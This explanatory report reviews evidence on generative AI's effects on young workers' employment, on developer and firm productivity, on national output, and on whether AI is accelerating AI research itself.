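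The payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. At the ADP firms, young workers' employment between 2022 and 2024 grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, the difference was only 2 points, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. Their results differ most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of the difference between the sources, but without the weights the national gap is still only about 5 points.

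Some of the other evidence fits AI better than it fits other explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which separate cases where the model does a task for someone from cases where it helps the person do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use, and had no significant relationship with the other kind. A general decline in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. The researchers still call their findings descriptive and say that they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

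### The trend before ChatGPT

The comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs is an example of difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before AI was introduced.

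Among young workers, employment in the most and least exposed jobs did not move together even before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis for firms they could follow from 2018. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, probably because people in office jobs could keep working through the pandemic. It then fell by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points came by November 2022 and only reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 came afterwards.

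Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic boom would have stopped at the old level, so the further decline needs another cause. That is a good reason to doubt that the boom explains everything. But their figures also imply that the relative decline was about 5.4 points a year before ChatGPT and 4.7 points a year after it, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted slightly more of a decline than occurred. If AI caused the later part, its effect began just as the pandemic effect ended, and continued the decline at about the same rate. This may have happened, but the trend shows no break at the release of ChatGPT.

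### Interest rates, overhiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit them with suggesting a test of the interest-rate explanation. If higher rates caused the gap, it should be concentrated in occupations that usually lose jobs when rates rise, and it should stop widening once rates stop rising. Employment in AI-exposed jobs is generally less sensitive to interest rates, because the most sensitive occupations include construction. *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* notes that it isn't clear why higher rates should hurt AI-exposed jobs more than others.

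The table shows how much the estimated gap for young workers changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each rival explanation. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth.

| Rival taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
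| Remote work, from job adverts | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Remote work, from the nature of the tasks | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work (from adverts) and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates hardly matter in these estimates, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It might not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies that depended on cheap funding.

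If overhiring during the pandemic caused the decline, it should be concentrated in technology and end once firms return to normal staffing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, the gap was essentially unchanged, and when they then removed technology firms, it was slightly smaller. This is fairly strong evidence that overhiring at technology firms alone does not explain the decline. Other employers could have overhired office staff too, but that would not easily explain why the decline continued past the pre-pandemic level.

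Firms may also have stopped hiring without laying many people off. This would hurt young people most because they still need to be hired. Exposed jobs also require a degree more often, so people enter them later. If this combination caused the gap, the gap should mostly disappear in jobs that don't need a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in those jobs, and also among workers aged 18 to 21.

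Controlling for education is the only adjustment that cuts the estimate by half or more. Once the share of workers with a degree is taken into account, the gap is only marginally significant for firms followed since 2018, and not significant for those followed since 2021. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for other reasons, including disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimates are better. But AI may also be good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that a degree provides, and controlling for education would then remove part of the effect of AI. Krueger had the same difficulty with occupation, because learning to use a computer may be how someone gets into a better-paid job.

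### Remote work

Remote work is the rival explanation with the most evidence. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this with records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to suit remote work. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean they ranked occupations identically.

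Lambert and Schindler find that AI exposure and remote work, taken separately, predict the decline in junior hiring about equally well. When they compare occupations within states and regions, one standard deviation more AI exposure goes with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires after 2022. For remote work, the fall is 1.69 points. When they include both measures in the same equation, the fall for remote work is still 1.42 points, but the fall for AI exposure shrinks to 0.41. They find a similar result when they compare firms.

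An equation that includes both AI exposure and the ability to work from home relies on occupations where the two differ to separate their effects. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home, while lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but are less exposed to AI. If remote work were the whole explanation, exposed jobs that people must do in person should not have lost young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at in-person jobs and found that young workers' employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher.

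Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran Lambert and Schindler's equation on the ADP payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.52 points in the junior share of hires since 2019, while remote work was associated with a small rise. Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by the seniority of the position and the worker's history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age, so a 24-year-old who takes a senior post counts as junior only in the payroll data. The samples also differ, and nobody has yet established which difference causes the disagreement.

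Both results are weaker than they look. In the payroll version, the coefficient for AI was already −0.59 in 2018, almost the same as in 2022, so part of the apparent fall comes from choosing 2019 as the baseline. The fall is 1.52 points measured from 2019, but only 0.93 measured from 2018. In Lambert and Schindler's version, the AI measure may be less accurate than the one for remote work, and when two related measures are included together, the estimate for the more accurate one tends to pick up the effects of both. They simulated this problem and found that measurement errors would have to be implausibly large to reverse their conclusion. But the simulation assumed that the errors were purely random, and the results of another of their checks don't fit that assumption.

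The timing partly supports remote work as an explanation. Deming's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT appeared. The gap later grew to 8 to 11 points, so roughly half of the decline came before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler themselves describe a dip in 2020 and 2021 and a downward break from late 2022. The later break fits AI better, although few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks.

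The best test would compare changes in hiring at firms that adopted a technology with changes at similar firms that did not. Lambert and Schindler did this for remote work. They found that firms advertising remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from hiring beginners by about 0.7 to 1.2 points more than other firms with similar exposure to remote work and AI. Selection remains possible because these firms chose to offer remote work, but a firm's own adoption is more direct evidence than a rating of occupations. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable data on which firms adopted AI. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York links jobs suited to remote work to as much as 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

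Comparing countries could also help, because AI tools reached most rich countries at about the same time, while habits of remote work differ. If remote work caused the decline in junior hiring, hiring should have fallen less in countries where most people went back to the office. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work was usually the better predictor within each of their four countries, although one of their two comparisons of new hires in Britain showed significant effects of both remote work and AI. They did not test whether junior hiring fell more in countries with more remote work.

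### Danish workers who used chatbots

Denmark has the adoption data that most of the American studies lack. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. To reduce selection, they used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbots, because an employer's policy depends less on any one worker's ability than that worker's own decision to use a chatbot does.

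*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the March 2026 version of the study, found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 version also found no effect and ruled out any larger than 1 per cent. Workers reported saving 3 per cent of their time on average, but little of that reached their pay. AI did change what people worked on, as employers created new tasks such as checking AI output. Chatbot users also moved into better-paid occupations slightly more often, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

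The Danish study and the payroll study conflict less than they seem to, because the earnings and hours of people with jobs can stay the same while firms hire fewer beginners. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whole workplaces, and *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports that the null result holds for early-career jobs. The Danish study ends earlier, about two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI systems were less capable. This may explain some of the difference but not all of it, because the American payroll data already showed a 13-point gap for 2022 to 2024. The broader American survey found a 2-point gap, which is much closer to the Danish result.

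Denmark's labour market also differs from that of the United States. And if a firm without chatbots stops hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters will miss that effect or even show the opposite.

Evidence from elsewhere on firms that adopt AI is mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in a study described by Lambert and Schindler, identified American firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI and found that these firms hired fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot test this because ADP removes firm names from its data. They compared states instead, and found that the decline for exposed young workers was sharpest in states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These states may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

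### A small group and a flat average

Employment in the ADP sample as a whole grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. They note that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. This is compatible with a large effect on young workers, because there are few of them. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, which is at most 5.7 per cent of all workers. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 in that group comes to about 1.2 per cent of total employment:

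0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

Without the shortfall, total employment would have grown by about 7 per cent instead of 6, and nobody could have attributed that difference to AI from the total alone. If firms hired older workers in place of the missing young ones, even that difference would disappear. The Danish study also could not rule out an average effect of this size, since it excluded only effects larger than 2 per cent. But this doesn't reconcile the payroll study with the Danish result for early-career jobs, which concerns the small group itself.

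The 19 per cent shortfall can also overstate the loss to young people. Suppose that without AI, 100 young people would work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and that AI leads ten of the first group to take other jobs instead. The groups become 90 and 110, and the formula gives a shortfall of 18 per cent although nobody is out of work. The estimates for American railways had the same problem because some counties gained trade that others lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often employed workers switched between more and less exposed jobs, but that measure doesn't include graduates who take a less exposed first job.

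Something like this probably happened to some degree. For every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, there were about six fewer in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and about four more in the others. Young workers' total employment fell by about 2 per cent, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 per cent.

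## Why gains on tasks may not reach national output

Most of the large effects researchers have measured for AI are on single tasks, such as writing code or answering a customer. Before such a gain can show up in GDP, it has to make a whole job more productive, then a firm, then an industry, and the national accounts have to record it. Part of the gain can disappear at each step. The accounts can also record part of a real gain under the wrong heading or miss it entirely. Forecasters need to distinguish gains that disappeared from gains that were misrecorded, because a gain that the accounts miss may already be changing the economy.

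Gains from AI are easiest to trace in software, because developers adopted AI early and their tools log most of what they do.

### From writing code to releasing software

Suppose a developer spends 30 per cent of her week writing code, and AI makes that part five times faster. A week's work now takes 0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 5 = 0.76 of a week, so she gets through about 32 per cent more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, her other work would still take 0.70 of a week, and her output would rise by only 43 per cent.

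*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of such gains carries through from writing code to shipping it. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools are autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the percentage change in a developer's weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for others to check.

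| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects contributed to | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not estimated | 30 |

The gain shrinks from a seventeenfold increase in lines of code to 30 per cent more releases. These totals combine effects on different groups of adopters, so they suggest what a developer with all three kinds of tool might gain. Some of the extra lines are padding, because agents write wordier code than people do.

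Developers may adopt a tool when they start a busy project, so commits could rise after adoption even if the tool had no effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23 per cent after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, though Docker itself may have caused some of that rise. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109 per cent rise for interactive agents, but not most of it.

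Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. Their best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. If human effort stays the same, and input and output are multiples of their levels before AI, the model for one stage is:

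output = (0.75 ÷ input³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines as before. Under the formula, this gives 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and it matches the autocomplete figures closely because they chose its two parameters to do so. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice the limit for a tool that only writes code, which suggests that they also help with later stages. If AI takes over more of those stages, releases could rise much faster than they have so far.

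The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it raises output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in the data release for *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. People would have written most of those functions anyway.

### From the developer to the firm

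A company can also gain less than its developers do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the company's software each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. By April 2026 active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Merged requests per engineer, the firm's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

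AI was responsible for only part of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they found that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. That later gain is less certain, because productive developers also use the tools more. Two methods that compare AI users only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI give an average gain of 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result is significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

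The added code still had to go through review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review replaced the lost human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses defects that take longer to appear. If there are many of these, fixing them will reduce the firm's later output and offset some of the gain.

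The firm's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request. GDP counts a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, so this spending reduces the software company's contribution to GDP but adds to the AI supplier's. He et al. could not measure the value of the added code.

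The company was unusually well placed to gain from AI, because it set no limits on AI spending and had a lot of new code. AI adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the increase in older projects was not statistically significant.

Some of these losses may be temporary. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the bottlenecks come from ways of working that predate AI. He suggested smaller teams and more staff for merging, releasing and maintaining software. The gains from electric motors in American factories were similarly delayed.

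### From the firm to its customers

More software is useful only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for the Chrome browser also rose sharply. New apps in Google's store recovered somewhat from a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

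Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. New Apple apps received about as many ratings in total in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and total downloads of new Android apps were also about the same. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no more time to find and try them than before, but it isn't possible to tell which from these data.

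Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps did not suit users better than the old ones, but their evidence for this is weaker. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that find an audience falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that find an audience still rises by a third. Their figures also leave out software that firms write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

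### What the national accounts miss

National accountants value the software a firm writes for itself mainly by what it cost to produce, which is mostly programmers' pay. If the programmers produce twice as much useful software for the same pay, recorded investment hardly changes. The gain appears only later, if the software helps the firm sell more or spend less.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), discusses a related problem in measuring the output of services. Statisticians often infer this output from revenue, so they need to know how prices have changed. If a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts and halves its price for each, its revenue stays the same. Statisticians will record a doubling of output if they notice the price cut, but no change if they miss it.

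Other errors affect only how the gain is attributed, and GDP still includes it. As Soto and colleagues point out, the accounts may assign AI's effect to capital when it belongs in total factor productivity, or the reverse. The gain may also appear in an industry that buys AI services instead of the one that sells them.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reduced the path from task to economy to one multiplication in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*:

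rise in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could do or assist about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their importance in GDP. He assumed that firms would find this worthwhile for 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments on writing and customer support suggested an average saving of 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so the total cost of that work would fall by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over ten years, which Acemoglu presents as an upper limit.

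The table shows how the result changes with larger inputs.

| Assumptions | Tasks affected (%) | Cost saving (%) | Gain over ten years (%) | Gain per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6 | 14.4 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Twice the cost saving | 4.6 | 28.8 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| AI pays off in every exposed task | 20 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| Both of these changes | 20 | 28.8 | 5.8 | 0.56 |
| AI pays off in half of all tasks, with large savings | 50 | 40 | 20 | 1.8 |

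The share of tasks makes the biggest difference because it could rise more than twentyfold from Acemoglu's figure before reaching 100 per cent, whereas the cost saving could rise only sevenfold. His estimate of that share depends heavily on the 23 per cent figure, which comes from a study of computer vision rather than the chatbots and agents that most firms now buy. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar framework in 2024 and found gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, according to Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*.

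Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings may still be too high for the tasks he includes, because they come from experiments on single tasks. The software studies show that much of the gain on a single task can disappear before the software reaches customers.

The formula also works only for fairly small changes. If the cost of everything fell by half, the same resources could produce twice as much, but the formula gives a gain of only 50 per cent. It also leaves out new products and faster invention. People who expect AI to raise growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year usually think it will do so by speeding up research, so Acemoglu's result is evidence about ordinary automation and has little bearing on their argument.

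### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of adoption vary widely because survey questions differ. The Census Bureau asks American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Baslandze and colleagues asked financial executives whether their firm had spent any money on AI over the past year. In late 2025, 59 per cent said yes, and 85 per cent expected to spend something in 2026. A single subscription is enough to count, and big firms are overrepresented in the sample. Software developers are far ahead of both groups, with more than 70 per cent using AI every day, according to a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite.

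Most firms spend little on AI. The median firm in the executive survey spent about $2,000 in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. Nearly half of the large firms (at least 500 employees) expected to spend less than $250 per employee. By contrast, the software company that He and colleagues studied was spending at an annual rate of more than $10,000 per developer. Among firms that had spent nothing, 42 per cent said the technology was not mature enough, and 36 per cent said their workers lacked the training.

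Shallow use is a simple explanation for a small national effect. It also means the effect could grow quickly, because a firm that already has subscriptions can use them more without a long adoption process. But some of the remaining firms may have little work that AI can do.

### What executives report

Baslandze and colleagues also asked the executives how their firms' use of AI had affected a list of outcomes over the previous 12 months, including "labor productivity (output per worker)", total employment and revenue. They received 748 responses between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly from chief financial officers. For each outcome, respondents chose a range, such as "little to no change" or an increase of 1 to 5 per cent, and the researchers used its midpoint.

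On average, the executives said that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025, and they expected 3.0 per cent in 2026. At least half reported no effect in 2025. Their answers about revenue and employment give a second estimate:

implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

This gives an implied gain of only 0.6 per cent for 2025 and 1.8 per cent for 2026. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind real improvements, and note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about equal to the implied gain for 2026. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. If they were too optimistic about AI in 2025, they may have been too optimistic about 2026 too.

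Even the lower figure, 0.6 percentage points, would be more than a quarter of American labour productivity growth in 2025, which was a little over 2 per cent. After subtracting the effect of additional capital, the executives' answers imply that revenue-based total factor productivity rose by 0.5 per cent in a single year, most of the gain Acemoglu allowed for over ten years. Either his inputs were much too low, or the executives overestimated the effect of AI.

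There are good reasons to doubt the executives' estimates. The executives could not observe how their firms would have performed without AI, so they had to separate its effect from other causes themselves. Baslandze and colleagues see it as an advantage that they could ask about this effect directly, but asking directly left the separation to the executives. Baslandze and colleagues also show that the survey's respondents forecast sales, prices and wages accurately. This is only modest reassurance, because finance departments record those quantities and can learn from their mistakes, while firms have no record of the effect of AI. Executives who approved the spending on AI also have a reason to believe that it worked.

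Revenue is also a poor measure of what the country gains. In the survey, the implied gains for 2025 were about 0.8 points larger at firms that had invested in AI to reach or serve customers better. Firms that had invested to cut labour costs or make production more efficient showed no clear difference. Better marketing may win customers from a competitor, which raises the firm's revenue without adding to national output.

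Yotzov and colleagues surveyed corporate managers in several countries at about the same time. Baslandze and colleagues say that those results mostly agree with their own, with managers reporting small effects on productivity and employment so far and expecting moderate ones. The agreement makes it less likely that the findings come from an unusual sample, but managers everywhere have the same difficulty judging what AI has done.

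### Exposed and unexposed industries

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that can use it most. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by AI exposure, with information, finance, and professional and business services in the most exposed group and industries such as construction, transport and hospitality in the least. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the exposed industries were probably ahead for other reasons, such as heavy use of computers. A widening gap would be better evidence of an effect of AI, and Soto and colleagues recommend watching for one.

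The absence of a gap between industries is only weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because the expected gap is small. In the executive survey, the implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8 per cent in finance and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The formula for detection times implies that a lasting difference of 0.4 points would take more than a century to detect if it were as noisy as national productivity growth. Finance and professional services are also among the industries whose output is hardest to measure. Still, a gain of several points a year would probably have shown up.

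### Building AI and using it

Building data centres adds to GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive. How much it adds depends on where the equipment comes from. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, $40 million of it on American construction and engineering and $60 million on imported servers. The full amount counts as investment, but statisticians subtract imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

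Soto and colleagues estimated that software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth, net of trade, from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In quarters when imports of computer equipment jumped, they offset much of the investment. Estimates that leave out imports can therefore make the American economy look far more dependent on AI than it is. Even adjusted for trade, the estimate is rough, because it includes ordinary office computers and software and has to assume how much of each category is imported.

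Capital spending adds to GDP growth only while it increases. If companies spend the same amount next year as this year, GDP stays higher than it would be without the spending, but the spending adds nothing to that year's growth. GDP also doesn't subtract wear on equipment. A server that costs $30,000 and lasts five years has to produce $6,000 a year just to pay for its replacement, and GDP includes that $6,000.

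Using AI affects output differently from building data centres. Once installed, the servers are part of the capital stock even if they were imported, and the AI services they supply count as American output. Firms that buy these services may produce more with the same staff, and this could continue long after construction levels off. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15 per cent of the average surveyed firm's implied gain in 2025 to additional capital. Most firms rent AI, so the data centres appear in the accounts of a few technology companies rather than their own.

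### Other explanations for faster productivity growth

American productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before. Chance could explain the difference, and so could several causes other than AI.

Lower immigration is one possible explanation for the rise in labour productivity growth, because it leaves more equipment for each worker. If capital receives 30 per cent of income, a one-point fall in the growth of hours adds 0.3 points to labour productivity growth and nothing to total factor productivity growth. Annual growth in hours would have to fall by more than two points to explain a rise of 0.7 points. The effect could be larger if the missing workers would have taken jobs with below-average output. But immigration was higher in 2024 than in 2025, and productivity also grew faster in 2024, which is the opposite of what we would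 expect if lower immigration were the cause.

Tariffs mainly affect the timing of the figures. Importers rushed to buy foreign goods before the tariffs of 2025 took effect. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP and should add the same amount back as inventory, but they may not count the inventory until later. Measured output then dips and rebounds, and measured productivity moves with it. This is a good reason to distrust the figures for single quarters in 2025, but it can't explain faster growth in 2023 and 2024. In the long run, tariffs should lower productivity, because they shift production towards firms that would otherwise lose to foreign competitors.

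Firms may also be using their existing equipment more. The accounts count machines but mostly not how many hours they run, so a factory that adds a night shift will appear to have raised its total factor productivity. With the same 30 per cent share for capital, running all equipment 2 per cent more would add 0.6 per cent to output, but only once. To add 0.7 points every year, firms would have to run their equipment about 2.3 per cent more each year, which adds up to about 15 per cent more after six years. More intensive use could therefore explain a single year of faster productivity growth but is unlikely to explain a lasting rise.

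The effect of cautious hiring on productivity is harder to separate from that of AI. A firm that is unsure about demand may put off hiring and ask its staff to do more. Output per hour then rises until demand falls or the firm has to recruit. Such caution should affect exposed and unexposed industries alike, which fits the steady trends that Soto and colleagues found. But firms may also put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, and productivity would then rise because of AI that the firms have not yet used.

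## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies use their own models to do AI research. If each better model helps researchers build the next one even sooner, progress could keep speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop as AI systems enlarging the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Many forecasts of transformative AI within a few years depend on this feedback, because without it AI would probably have to change the economy firm by firm, as electricity did.

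The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

The feedback could also become strong before it affects national statistics. Only a few companies do this research, and faster progress inside them adds little to GDP until other firms use the resulting models. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case research would accelerate while economic growth hardly changed.

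### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what AI systems can do, but not how much they speed up AI development. For that, the company says, people need evidence from inside AI companies. By its own count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite several other company figures:

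- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.
- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive.
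- At OpenAI, the share of research compute (computing power) devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

The figures for code have the same weakness as those from ordinary software firms, where most of the extra code did not lead to extra releases. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant because it tests judgement, but it shows how often Claude chose better, not how much faster the research went as a result. OpenAI's figure measures spending and suggests that OpenAI finds AI coding worth paying for, but a share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less.

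Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. Gains could continue while humans keep control of the direction, letting a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could take over its own development entirely. Anthropic thinks it is now on the second path.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

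As with the developer who writes code for only part of her week, the work that AI leaves unchanged limits the overall gain. With each share measured by the time the work used to take:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share of work sped up ÷ how many times faster it goes)

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The work then takes 0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster overall. The part that AI did not speed up takes more than two thirds of the new total.

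| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that work goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only until the other parts become the limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic gives itself as an example, because human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

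Experiments could be a harder constraint, because they need compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If an experiment takes three days to run, writing its code faster does not shorten the run. A researcher can use that time to plan better experiments, so the formula may be too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much.

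### Anthropic's test of acceleration

Anthropic has set a threshold for what it calls "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. The quantity to estimate is:

AI-attributable acceleration = actual pace of progress ÷ pace the company would have achieved without AI's help

Measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research requires a comparison with a company that has the same staff and compute but no AI assistance, and no such company exists. The company's own pace a year earlier is a poor substitute, because compute usually grows too. Suppose a company's research compute triples in a year, which alone would make its research 1.7 times faster, and AI makes it a further 3.6 times faster. Research speeds up about sixfold, but that total is not enough to work out how much of the increase came from AI.

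The problem is worse near the threshold. If the pace of research only doubles while compute triples, and the extra compute alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, AI contributed a factor of less than 1.2. If the extra compute alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only 1.25, AI contributed a factor of 1.6. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive.

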